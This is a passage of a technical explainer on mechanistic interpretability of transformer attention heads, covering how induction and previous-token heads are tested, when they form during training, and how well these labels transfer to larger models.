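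Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models. In two-layer models, they say, the only other plausible candidates are basic copying heads, but one-layer models also have these and show much less in-context learning. They consider the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they didn't run any on their full-scale models. Crosbie and Shutova later removed induction heads from models with 8 and 20 billion parameters and found performance drops of up to about 32% on abstract pattern-recognition tasks (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*).

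### Replacing the pattern with an ideal one

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing that it matters because of the attention pattern its label describes. To test this, we can keep the head's OV circuit and replace its attention pattern with the one the label predicts. If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_A$ the loss without the head, and $L_R$ the loss with the ideal pattern, the share of the loss difference that we recover is

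$$\frac{L_A - L_R}{L_A - L_0}$$

This is 100% if the ideal pattern works as well as the real one, and 0% if it works no better than removing the head. It is negative if the replacement is worse than removal and above 100% if the replacement improves on the original, so it isn't a true fraction.

In his comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis tested an induction head with this kind of replacement. His rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. Replacing a previous-token head's pattern with exact previous-token attention recovered 99%.

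The 99% is strong evidence that exact previous-token attention is a good enough description for predicting the model's loss. The real pattern may still differ from it in places where the difference hardly affects the average loss.

For the induction head, the rule leaves about a quarter of the loss difference unrecovered. Loss is an average over many predictions, and a few large errors can outweigh many small ones, so this fraction doesn't measure how often the head does something else or how much attention it gives to other tokens. The rule might divide attention badly between several matches, or between a match and the first token. The head might also respond to tokens that are similar but not identical, or do something different when there is no match.

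We can distinguish these possibilities by calculating the missing loss separately for different kinds of positions. If most of it is at positions with several matches, we should look at how the head divides its attention among them. If most of it is at positions without a match, the head probably has another function, so the label "induction head" is incomplete.

Pattern replacement leaves the OV circuit unchanged, so it doesn't test whether we understand what the head writes. It can also make a complicated rule look better than it is. If we keep adding exceptions until the rule reproduces the head's behavior on our test texts, we need new texts to check whether it works in general.

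### Testing how a head finds its matches

Scherlis's rule specifies where an induction head attends but not how it finds the match. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test explanations of how a model produces a behavior. We state which parts of the model matter for the behavior and what information they use, then resample everything the explanation treats as irrelevant at once. If the explanation is right, the loss should stay about the same.

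The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers found two induction heads and a previous-token head by inspecting attention patterns. They then measured the model's loss on web text, counting only predictions that follow tokens for which repeating an earlier continuation tends to help. The loss was 0.160 for the intact model and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text as input.

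According to the simple account, the queries and values of the induction heads come only from token embeddings, and their keys come only from what the previous-token head moves from one position back. The researchers tested these claims separately and together, then made the account more detailed. The table gives the share of the 0.053 that each version recovered:

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
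|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Includes the average effects of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also corrects for heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also includes some exceptions in the previous-token head's pattern | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

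In every row, the last figure is close to the product of the other three. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36. The errors seem to accumulate, so three partly correct claims can combine into a poor explanation.

The simple account did worst on the queries. Induction heads read more than the embedding of the current token, because first-layer heads have already changed the residual stream at that position. Using three positions improved the results, as we would expect if the heads match longer sequences. This improvement is consistent with Scherlis's extra 10% and with the context-sensitive induction heads that Saanum found in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

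The fourth row concerns three first-layer heads that often attend to every copy of the current token. All the copies have the same embedding, and this model doesn't add position vectors to the residual stream, so each head writes the same vector whichever copies it attends to. It therefore acts almost as if it attended only to the current token. An average attention pattern hides the attention to other copies, because they are in different places in each text.

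The previous-token head also has exceptions. In "I've", it attends from "ve" to "I" and skips the apostrophe, and when the previous token is "a", it attends two tokens back. These exceptions can be consistent with Scherlis's 99% because the two tests use different replacements. Scrubbing takes the head's pattern from another text, so that pattern, unlike exact previous-token attention, may put attention on a different token at an important position.

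The 35% doesn't contradict Scherlis's 65% for the induction head either. A head can attend to roughly the tokens we expect while using more information to find them than our explanation includes. The scrubbing results are therefore evidence that the simple two-head mechanism is incomplete, but not that the behavioral label is wrong. The researchers had asked some people who worked on the 2022 induction-head paper to guess the 35% figure. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently didn't think the simple account was complete.

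Even a high percentage would not prove an explanation correct. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data. It can also overrate an explanation that ignores heads that work against the behavior. Where the behavior gives the right answer, those heads only raise the loss, so scrubbing them lowers it and can hide other omissions.

One of the Redwood researchers later commented that the negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. The researcher doubted that very faithful explanations were feasible for anything but toy models, and thought that few people had adopted the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had been useful for several toy models, and that an explanation of how one of them did modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

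### Removing virtual heads

We can't remove a virtual attention head by setting an output to zero, because it isn't a separate component. This is why Elhage and colleagues compared runs with fixed attention patterns instead, and a little algebra shows what each run includes. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ stand for everything that the first-layer and second-layer heads do to the stream, the final stream is

$$(1+H_2)(1+H_1)x = x + H_1x + H_2x + H_2H_1x$$

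The last term is the combined effect of all the virtual heads, and it first appears in the third run:

| Run | Each head adds | Final stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | $x$ |
| 2 | Its output from run 1 | $x + H_1x + H_2x$ |
| 3 | Its output from run 2 | All four terms |

The reduction in loss from run 1 to run 2 is the contribution of single heads, and the reduction from run 2 to run 3 is the contribution of virtual heads. In a deeper model, each further run would add chains one head longer, so we never have to calculate the terms individually.

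Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads made little difference in their two-layer model. They then divided the single-head terms by layer and concluded that the second-layer heads were most worth studying. First-layer heads could still be important, because every run included their effects on later attention patterns.

The method also counts only the improvements from virtual heads that single heads haven't already made, so the measured contribution of virtual heads could be larger if we added the terms in a different order. Redwood's results are broadly consistent with the method's results, because Redwood's induction heads worked fairly well when their values were computed from embeddings alone. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

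### A verdict on one head

Suppose that we have tested a second-layer head in a small attention-only model and obtained these invented results:

| Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score with repeated blocks of 20, 50 and 90 random tokens | 0.62, 0.60 and 0.61 | It attends mostly to the token after an earlier copy, at any of these distances |
| OV circuit | Eigenvalue score of 0.93, with 91% of diagonal entries positive | It raises the logits of most tokens it attends to |
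| Resampling ablation on ordinary text | Loss rises from 3.40 to 3.46, compared with an average rise of 0.01 for other heads in the layer | The model uses the head |
| The same ablation, by position | Loss rises by 0.51 at the 10% of positions that repeat an earlier continuation, and by 0.01 elsewhere | The model uses it mainly to predict repetition |
| Exact-match pattern in place of the real one | Loss of 3.42, or 67% of the difference recovered | Exact matching explains much of its effect, but not all |

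A suitable label would be: "This is an induction head, judging by its behavior on random tokens. On ordinary text, it mainly helps predict repeated continuations, and exact matching accounts for about two thirds of its effect on the loss."

The label shouldn't mention a previous-token head, because none of these tests examined how the induction head finds its matches. To test this, we could replace the output of a first-layer previous-token head with its output on another text and measure the induction score again. If the score fell from about 0.6 to nearly zero, and removing other first-layer heads had little effect, we could add to the label that the induction head depends on that previous-token head when it processes repeated random tokens.

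## When and why each head type forms in training

A transformer starts training with random weights, so at first none of its heads has a recognizable function. To find out when these functions develop, researchers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and run the same tests on each one. Olsson and colleagues did this for 34 models, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

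### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly, early in training, in every model they studied with more than one layer. Over the same period, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training. The overall loss also fell unusually fast for a while, leaving a small bump in a curve that otherwise kept flattening. They call this a phase change, and the one-layer models didn't go through it.

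The phase change took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. (Some copies of the text say "13 billion" because they have lost a dash. That figure is impossible, since the small models trained on only about 10 billion tokens.)

The researchers also compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the phase change. Most of the differences were at repeated tokens. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". A newly formed induction head would cause both changes.

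Changes in the training settings don't seem to explain the timing of the phase change. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, dropped only after about 5 billion tokens, when the small models had already gone through the change. The learning rate rose during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change, but it rose gradually. Small models trained only on internet books also went through the phase change.

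The evidence that the change is abrupt comes mostly from the small models, which have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens. For the larger models, the number of training steps doubled from one checkpoint to the next. One checkpoint was at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. With checkpoints that far apart, a fairly gradual change could look sudden.

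It is also strange that a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have about the same gap in loss between the two positions, 0.4 nats. The larger model predicts better at both positions, and most of its advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a text. Reducing the loss by a further 0.4 nats is probably harder when the loss is already low. The constant score therefore doesn't show that the same heads produce it in both models, or throughout training.

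### Giving a single layer access to the previous token

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that even a first-layer head could use the token before the source. They mixed each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $s$, between 0 and 1, and the first token keeps its ordinary key. In START A B C A, a head with $s = 0.3$ gives B a key that is 70% the key of A. If a full match adds 5 to the attention score, the second A gives B about 75% of its attention. The earlier example of an imprecise previous-token head gave the same result, but this head does not depend on another layer.

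With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models showed the in-context learning gain that ordinary one-layer models never show. Two-layer models showed it earlier than usual, presumably because they no longer had to learn a previous-token head first.

This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers made a change and observed its effect. But smeared keys also help with tasks other than induction. For example, a head could use them to attend to a noun only when "the" comes before it. The experiment shows that information about the preceding token is enough to produce the gain, and induction is the most obvious use for that information. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

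### Why the loss falls so suddenly

We can analyze the change more exactly in a task that requires only induction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of items and labels. The model might read "otter 7, heron 2, badger 5, heron" and have to answer "2". In the real task, every item and label is a random vector, so the model can't memorize the pairs.

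Muşat and colleagues use a two-layer model that has one head per layer and keeps each layer's output in a separate part of the residual stream. With 64-dimensional items, the model has about 115,000 weights. They prove that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model or the list. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that every training step uses the average over all possible data, and that rotating all the item vectors, all the label vectors or all the position vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged. Such rotations must then leave the average gradient unchanged too, which rules out nearly all possible weight changes.

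They then found by experiment that only three of the 19 numbers become large:

- The *output strength* determines how strongly the model outputs what the second head retrieves.
- The *matching strength* determines how much the final item attends to positions that have received a copy of the same item.
- The *previous-item strength* determines how much each label attends to the item before it.

Together, these three numbers make an induction head and its previous-token head. In an experiment where only these numbers could change, the model learned in nearly the same way, and slightly faster. The proof reduces learning to 19 dimensions, while the further reduction to three rests on this experiment.

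With ten pairs, the final item can attend to 21 positions, including its own. We can calculate how much attention it gives the correct label in this model, assuming that all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, and that the final item repeats the last one in the list:

| Previous-item strength | Matching strength | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 4.8% |
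| 0 | 5 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 80% |

Either strength is almost useless without the other. If both are zero, the model's best output is the average of everything in the list, which contains a little of the correct label and reduces the squared error only from 1 to 0.96. With both strengths at 5 and an output strength of 1, the error is about 0.04. The loss therefore stays nearly flat while the parts are developing and falls steeply once they work together.

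Muşat and colleagues also prove the order in which the three strengths pass 0.5, under similar assumptions and with only these three able to change. The output strength comes first, because outputting the average already helps slightly. The matching strength comes next, and the previous-item strength last.

Matching develops before the attention it relies on because an untrained first-layer head spreads its attention evenly. The tenth label therefore already receives 1/20 of the item before it, while the causal mask prevents earlier labels from receiving any of that item. This gives the second head a weak signal to match. Once matching has developed, the first head receives a strong gradient to attend to the right place, and the last step is quick.

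Because of this order, an attention-based induction score will stay low in checkpoints where the matching weights are still developing, as the third row of the table shows. We could therefore detect a developing induction head from its weights before we can detect it from its attention pattern.

### From counting tokens to counting pairs

Training on a different task goes through a similar sequence of stages. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes an experiment by Edelman and colleagues (2024) in which transformers predicted random sequences of two to eight symbols. Each symbol's probability depended on the previous symbol, and these probabilities kept changing, so the models had to infer them from the sequence.

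The models first predicted all symbols equally often. They then used the frequency of each symbol in the sequence, and finally the frequency of each symbol *after the current one*. For the sequence A B A C B A B C A, the three strategies give:

| Strategy | A next | B next | C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All symbols equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Count symbols | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| Count what followed A | 0% | 67% | 33% |

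A head that spreads its attention evenly and copies what it attends to can count symbols. The model of Muşat and colleagues does nearly the same in its first stage, where it outputs the average of the list. To count the symbols that followed A, the head must attend only to the tokens after earlier copies of A, as an induction head does. In both tasks, copying appears to come first, and the model then learns which tokens to copy.

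Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, checked for both kinds of heads in more standard transformers. Their models read a series of random vectors followed by one that is correlated with a single earlier vector, the match. The model has to output the vector that came after the match, apart from a fixed transformation and some noise. The match can be anywhere except at the end of the series, and only the correlation identifies it.

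In a two-layer model, the loss stayed flat, dropped sharply and flattened again. The previous-token and induction scores both rose from near chance to almost 1 during the drop. Muşat and colleagues proved that an induction head can't attend accurately until the previous-token head works. Both scores rising during the same drop is compatible with that order, because the induction head's attention becomes accurate quickly once the previous-token head works. Gonon and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 32 layers and sequences of up to 1,024 vectors. Some settings slowed the change or kept the model from learning the task, but every model that learned it had high scores for both heads.

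A sudden change therefore doesn't require properties specific to language. But these experiments can't show how important induction is for ordinary text, because their tasks are designed to require it.

### Learning to attend one position back

The position encoding affects how much a previous-token head has to learn. In the minimal task, a fixed transformation turns each item's position vector into its label's, so the model can learn the relation for all pairs by changing one number. Sinusoidal vectors work similarly, since the same rotation relates every position to the one before it.

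If the position vectors had no such regularity, the head would have to learn separately that position 5 should attend to position 4, position 6 to position 5, and so on. Muşat and colleagues saw this kind of weight structure in a more standard two-layer model with 32 positions, where the largest entries in the first layer's QK circuit linked each position to the one before it.

Gonon and colleagues found previous-token and induction heads in models based on both Llama 3, which uses rotary encodings, and GPT-2, which learns a vector for each position, so neither encoding is necessary for the heads to form. The encoding might still affect how soon they form, as results from the two-layer models with smeared keys suggest. Muşat and colleagues speculate that some position encodings could speed up learning by making a long context behave like a shorter one, but they leave this for future work.

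### Repetition has to be frequent and reliable

An induction head is useful only if the training text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues measure this repetition by its frequency and reliability. In K R M Z K R, the second K provides an opportunity for induction because K R appeared earlier. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that provide such an opportunity. *Reliability* is how often the earlier continuation comes next, as R does here.

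They trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with different combinations of frequency and reliability. The text otherwise followed the bigram statistics of English web pages. After training, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head in each model. The results fit a simple curve, on which the score reaches 0.5 when

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

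The earlier continuation has to be right about 89% of the time if 1% of tokens provide an opportunity, about 37% of the time if 10% do, and still about 16% of the time even if 90% do.

Reliability matters more than frequency for the formation of induction heads. Text with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90% contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, since 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both. Induction heads formed in the first case but not in the second, where copying the earlier continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten. Such copying could still help, because a 10% chance of being right is far better than a random guess from a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. But this advantage was apparently too small to produce a strong induction head within the one billion tokens of training.

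Other properties of the text mattered mainly when repetition was close to the limit. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed with only one kind of fully synthetic text. That text had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as natural languages do, and its tokens fell into groups whose members behaved similarly.

No synthetic text produced induction heads if the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before it, even when the researchers added a lot of reliable repetition. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such text may not learn to use earlier tokens. But this result depends on how we detect the heads, because some of these models showed partial signs of induction on measures other than attention.

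### Memorized pairs slow induction down

Even if one token reliably follows another within a text, the pair can do little to produce an induction head if the model can memorize it. For example, "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in any text, so once a model has learned this from its training data, finding an earlier occurrence in the text helps it less.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a follow-up to the study of item-label lists. In their two-layer model, memorized pairs need only one weight direction, which maps the current token directly to its usual successor and develops well before the three directions that make up an induction head.

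Suppose that a fraction $r$ of tokens are too rare to memorize, and that common tokens have an unusual successor in a fraction $v$ of cases. Once the model has memorized the usual pairs, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks by a factor of

$$r + (1-r)\,v$$

This is the share of predictions for which memory doesn't help. If both $r$ and $v$ are 10%, the share is 0.19, so the induction head gets less than a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get. The formula is exact only for a very large vocabulary and perfect memorization.

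Repetition within a text has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs three times instead of once, the gradient is about three times as large, as long as the text contains many other pairs. The most useful text for learning induction should therefore repeat pairs that stay the same throughout the text but are hard to predict from other texts, such as the full name of a minor character in a novel.

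### Tracing heads back to training samples

To find out which real texts build induction heads, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how individual training samples affect a head. If $L(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$ and $f$ measures the head's behavior, such as its prefix-matching score, the estimated influence is

$$-\nabla L(z)^T H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

The two gradients show how the loss and the head's behavior change with the head's own weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The result approximates how much $f$ would change if the sample counted slightly more in training. Chen and colleagues calculated this for four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the part of training when the heads form.

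The most influential 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, program code, database entries and strings of meaningless characters. The samples that influenced different induction heads overlapped a lot, but they overlapped much less with the samples that influenced other heads.

The researchers then retrained the models with different data. When they kept influential samples (at most 10% of the total) from affecting the weights, the heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads and induction heads, though each type had its own set of influential samples.

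Chen and colleagues found that influential samples were evenly distributed over the period they traced, rather than concentrated in an unusual batch of repetitive text just before the sudden change. Samples from earlier or later in that period also worked when moved to the steps at which the heads were forming. When the researchers randomly excluded 95% of the samples, the induction score still rose somewhat. They conclude that the model gradually accumulates what it needs and changes suddenly when it has enough. This fits the flat loss and steep drop in the minimal task.

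The models with and without the extra samples reached similar scores in the end. Influential samples therefore seem to affect mainly how quickly the heads form, and ordinary text is enough to produce them eventually. The method measures only a sample's effect on the head's own weights, so it would miss text that helps an induction head by improving the previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model find patterns in the most influential samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text increased the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16% by the end of the period. The patterns came from the smallest model's influential samples, but they worked better for the largest model than patterns from its own.

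### Batch size and context length

Because the heads form after enough useful training, the time they take depends on how much text the model sees in each update of its weights. Aoyama and colleagues varied this in two-layer and larger models trained on web text. With $B$ texts per update and $C$ tokens per text, the number of updates before induction heads start to form is approximately

$$\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

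The number of parameters made no significant difference, from 50 million to 7 billion. The formula gives these examples:

| Texts per update | Tokens per text | Updates | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

With larger batches or longer texts, the heads form after fewer updates but more total tokens. With texts of 16 tokens or fewer, they didn't form at all.

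The formula predicts the researchers' own results with a correlation of 0.986, but it may not apply to every training setup. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, in texts of 8,192 tokens. For these settings, the formula gives a starting point of about 0.4 billion tokens, well below the 1 to 3 billion they reported. Part of the difference may be that Aoyama and colleagues measure the very beginning of the rise. Olsson and colleagues also used longer texts than any used to fit the formula, and their learning rate was still increasing for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

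In the formula for web text, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates needed to form an induction head by about 35%, but in the minimal task, doubling the number of item-label pairs roughly quadruples the time it takes. This apparent conflict probably arises because a longer web text contains more repetition, which gives the model more to learn from in each update, while a longer list of random pairs still contains only one useful match among more distractors. Aoyama and colleagues give a similar explanation for a conflict with another study of artificial recall tasks.

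Models that form induction heads earlier don't always reach a lower final loss. With the total number of training tokens fixed, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 texts made the heads form after fewer updates and lowered the final loss. With batches larger than 64, the heads formed after slightly fewer updates still, but the final loss rose.

### Which layer gets the induction head

In a two-layer model with one head per layer, an induction head can form only in the second layer. With three layers, there are three possible pairs of layers, and Musat and colleagues (2026) show that the random starting weights can determine which pair forms the circuit. They varied two of these weights. One controls how strongly the layer 2 head uses layer 1's output to match tokens, and the other controls how strongly the layer 3 head uses layer 2's output to do so.

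| Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting weights that favoured this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Strong matching from layer 2 to layer 1 and from layer 3 to layer 2 |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Strong matching from layer 2 to layer 1 |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Strong matching from layer 3 to layer 2 |

The pair with the strongest start wins only in the last row. In the middle row, the favourable weight isn't part of the winning pair. Musat and colleagues think this is because the first two pairs share a previous-token head in layer 1, so progress on one helps the other. The third pair needs the layer 2 head to attend to the previous token, which conflicts with both.

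This may also explain why the first pair benefits from a weight it doesn't use. Strong matching from layer 3 to layer 2 helps the third pair form, which interferes with the second and leaves the first with less competition. The training curves seem to support this explanation, but the model is very simple and the researchers varied only two starting weights.

If we train the same architecture twice on the same data, the induction head may end up in a different layer. A label such as "the head in layer 3 is an induction head" therefore applies to only one trained model, and we have to test the heads again after retraining.

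### Does induction cause the gain in in-context learning?

The phase change alone doesn't establish that induction heads caused the gain, because something else may have caused both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine heads from different layers in general. Induction heads would then be only one of several new mechanisms, and in larger models the others could account for more of the gain.

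Training experiments by Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that induction heads and in-context learning don't develop together by coincidence. Excluding influential samples slowed both the formation of induction heads and the improvement of in-context learning on Wikipedia text, and repeating those samples sped up both. But repetitive text could also teach a model other ways to use its context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause remains possible.

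Together with the ablations, these results are strong evidence that induction heads cause most of the gain in small attention-only models, measured as better prediction late in a text. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and Olsson and colleagues rate it as medium.

The case is much weaker for learning a task from examples. Suppose a prompt gives the French for "cat" and "dog" and then asks for "horse". The answer, "cheval", doesn't occur in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it. An induction head could still help the model follow the format of the examples, and removing induction heads does reduce performance on some abstract pattern tasks. But Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that attributes learning from examples mainly to other heads, called function vector heads. As mentioned earlier, the loss-based score is a poor guide to such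 tasks, so a sudden rise in it shows only when a model learns to reuse earlier text. The ability to learn tasks from examples may develop at a different time.

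## How far the labels carry over to larger models

In a two-layer attention-only model, we can identify a head from its attention pattern, its OV circuit and its connections to earlier heads. Larger models have MLPs and often hundreds of heads. Their attention patterns are just as easy to record, but the expanded OV matrix becomes unreliable, and a head with a high induction score may do more than repeat earlier text.

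### Why the expanded OV matrix loses its meaning

The expanded OV matrix is computed as if the head reads only the token's embedding at each position, which is true only in the first layer. In a deeper attention-only model, we can add a separate matrix for each path through earlier heads, because the model is linear once the attention patterns are fixed.

We can't do this in a model with MLPs. Suppose a neuron activates only if the stream contains both "bank" and information about "savings" that an earlier head moved there. The neuron's output depends on the combination, so it doesn't belong in a column for either word.

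In an invented example, a head in layer 8 gives all its attention to "bank". The embedding of "bank" adds 0.5 to the logit of "loan". The MLP outputs at that position add another 3 when "bank" follows "savings" and subtract 1 when it follows "river".

| Text | Entry in the expanded OV matrix | Real direct effect on "loan" |
|---|---|---|
| savings bank | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| river bank | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The entry is much too small in the first case and has the wrong sign in the second. MLPs after the head can also transform what it writes. Olsson and colleagues said in 2022 that they couldn't yet reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs.

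We can still read the circuits if we replace vocabulary tokens with something closer to what the head receives. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) replaces them with components learned from a model's weights. One of its examples is head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small, the previous-token head that other researchers have paired with induction heads. When this head attended from "went" to the preceding "John", some of the most important components represented names and words that follow names. Removing the important components suppressed the head's attention to the previous token.

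So content can contribute to the attention of a head that we label as positional. But this result comes from one pair of words, and the researchers also removed two components that are active on most inputs, so we can't tell how much the name components mattered by themselves.

### High scores and what they predict

Heads with high induction scores are easy to find in models with MLPs. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured prefix matching in eight small open models. The best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

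Removing that head had a less consistent effect. The study compared it with the effect of removing 24 random heads. The top induction head mattered significantly more for copying than the random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. In the GPT-2 models, its effect was weak or not significant, possibly because other induction heads compensated.

Removing the MLP in the same layer reduced the copying score about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia 70M, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. We therefore can't attribute the whole behavior to attention just because one head has a high score. But this doesn't show that the MLP helps to find or copy the match, because an MLP is much larger than a head and zeroing it disrupts many other things.

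The dependence on previous-token heads also seems to carry over, although the evidence is uneven. Xu removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and measured accuracy on random sequences with one repeated pair:

| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
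| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Pythia 1B gives the clearest result, because removing random heads did no harm and none of the previous-token heads were in Xu's set of induction heads. In the other two models, the two sets partly overlapped, so some of the damage may have come from removing induction heads directly. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the drop seen when previous-token heads were removed. The intact models were right at most 5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

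### How deep induction heads are

The location of induction heads changes with the type and size of the model. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of their small attention-only models. In models with MLPs and five or six layers, they were more often in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the layers.

An induction head needs only one earlier layer, so in a 40-layer model it could form in almost any layer after the first. Forming early may be useful because it leaves many layers to process what the head retrieves, but we can't tell from the location data whether this is the reason. We shouldn't expect induction heads to be near the end of a large model just because they are near the end of a small one.

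In the TinyStories model of S and colleagues, all five detected induction heads are in layer 12 of 24, counting from zero. The depth is unremarkable, but it is surprising that they share a layer. S and colleagues suggest that the model's compressed vectors are the cause. In each layer, all heads take their values and the content-based part of their keys from one 128-dimensional vector per token, while the positional part of the keys does not come from this vector. An induction head needs content in its keys to find the match and in its values to copy the token it attends to, so it may be more efficient for all the induction heads to use the same layer's vectors.

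This is plausible, but other results from the same study make it less convincing. If space in the compressed vectors were scarce, we would expect the model to use most of it, especially in layer 12. On average, 59 of the 128 dimensions accounted for 99% of the sum of the compression matrix's squared singular values. Layers 7, 11 and 15 used markedly more dimensions than the others, but layer 12 wasn't among them.

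Ordinary attention can also produce induction heads in a single layer, as it does in the small attention-only models. S and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one model and had no equivalent with ordinary attention to compare it with. To test their explanation, we would need to train several models of both kinds on the same data and see whether induction heads share a layer more often in the compressed ones.

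### Induction heads that translate

Large models also contain heads that pass the tests for induction but do something more abstract on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

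The translation head is in layer 7. Given an English sentence followed by its French and German translations, it attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. Because word order differs between the languages, its attention moves back and forth instead of staying at a fixed distance.

This head matches prefixes better than the literal copying head, but its copying score is only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even when it attends to the right word, it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first. If so, the copying score underestimates the head's contribution because it measures only direct effects.

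The pattern-matching head works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model has to predict the number, the head gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. It often skips lines that share a word with the current one but belong to another category. (The paper's table places this head in layer 8, while its text says layer 26.)

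The same rule describes all three heads if we loosen what counts as a match. On random tokens, each head matches the current token to an earlier copy and retrieves the token that followed it. On richer text, the earlier text only has to be similar. Earlier layers could make this possible by giving an English word and its French translation similar vectors, so that the QK circuit would match them as it would match two copies of one word. This explanation is a hypothesis, because nobody has traced it through the weights of this model.

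The label "induction head" therefore describes what a head can do with repeated random tokens, but the head may mostly do something else on ordinary text. It may not copy strongly either, since the translation head qualifies with a copying score of 0.20. For large models, it is more informative to report the two scores separately and describe what the head does on real examples.

A high prefix-matching score alone is also less reliable evidence of an induction head in large models. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, so they don't count as induction heads.

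### Heads that carry a representation of the task

The translation examples suggest that induction heads might explain how models learn tasks from a prompt. The main rival explanation is *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the French word". Adding this representation to a model's computation can make the model do the task without examples.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Yin and Steinhardt, compares the two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they used repeated blocks of 50 random tokens. To find function-vector heads, they used prompts with ten worked examples and measured each head in three steps:

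1. Average the head's output over many prompts for the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "cat" might be paired with the French for "dog".
3. Put the average output into the model as it reads the shuffled prompt, and measure how much this helps it give the right answer.

A head that contributes to the task should restore some of the information that the shuffling destroyed. This score depends on what the head writes, whereas their induction score depends only on where it attends.

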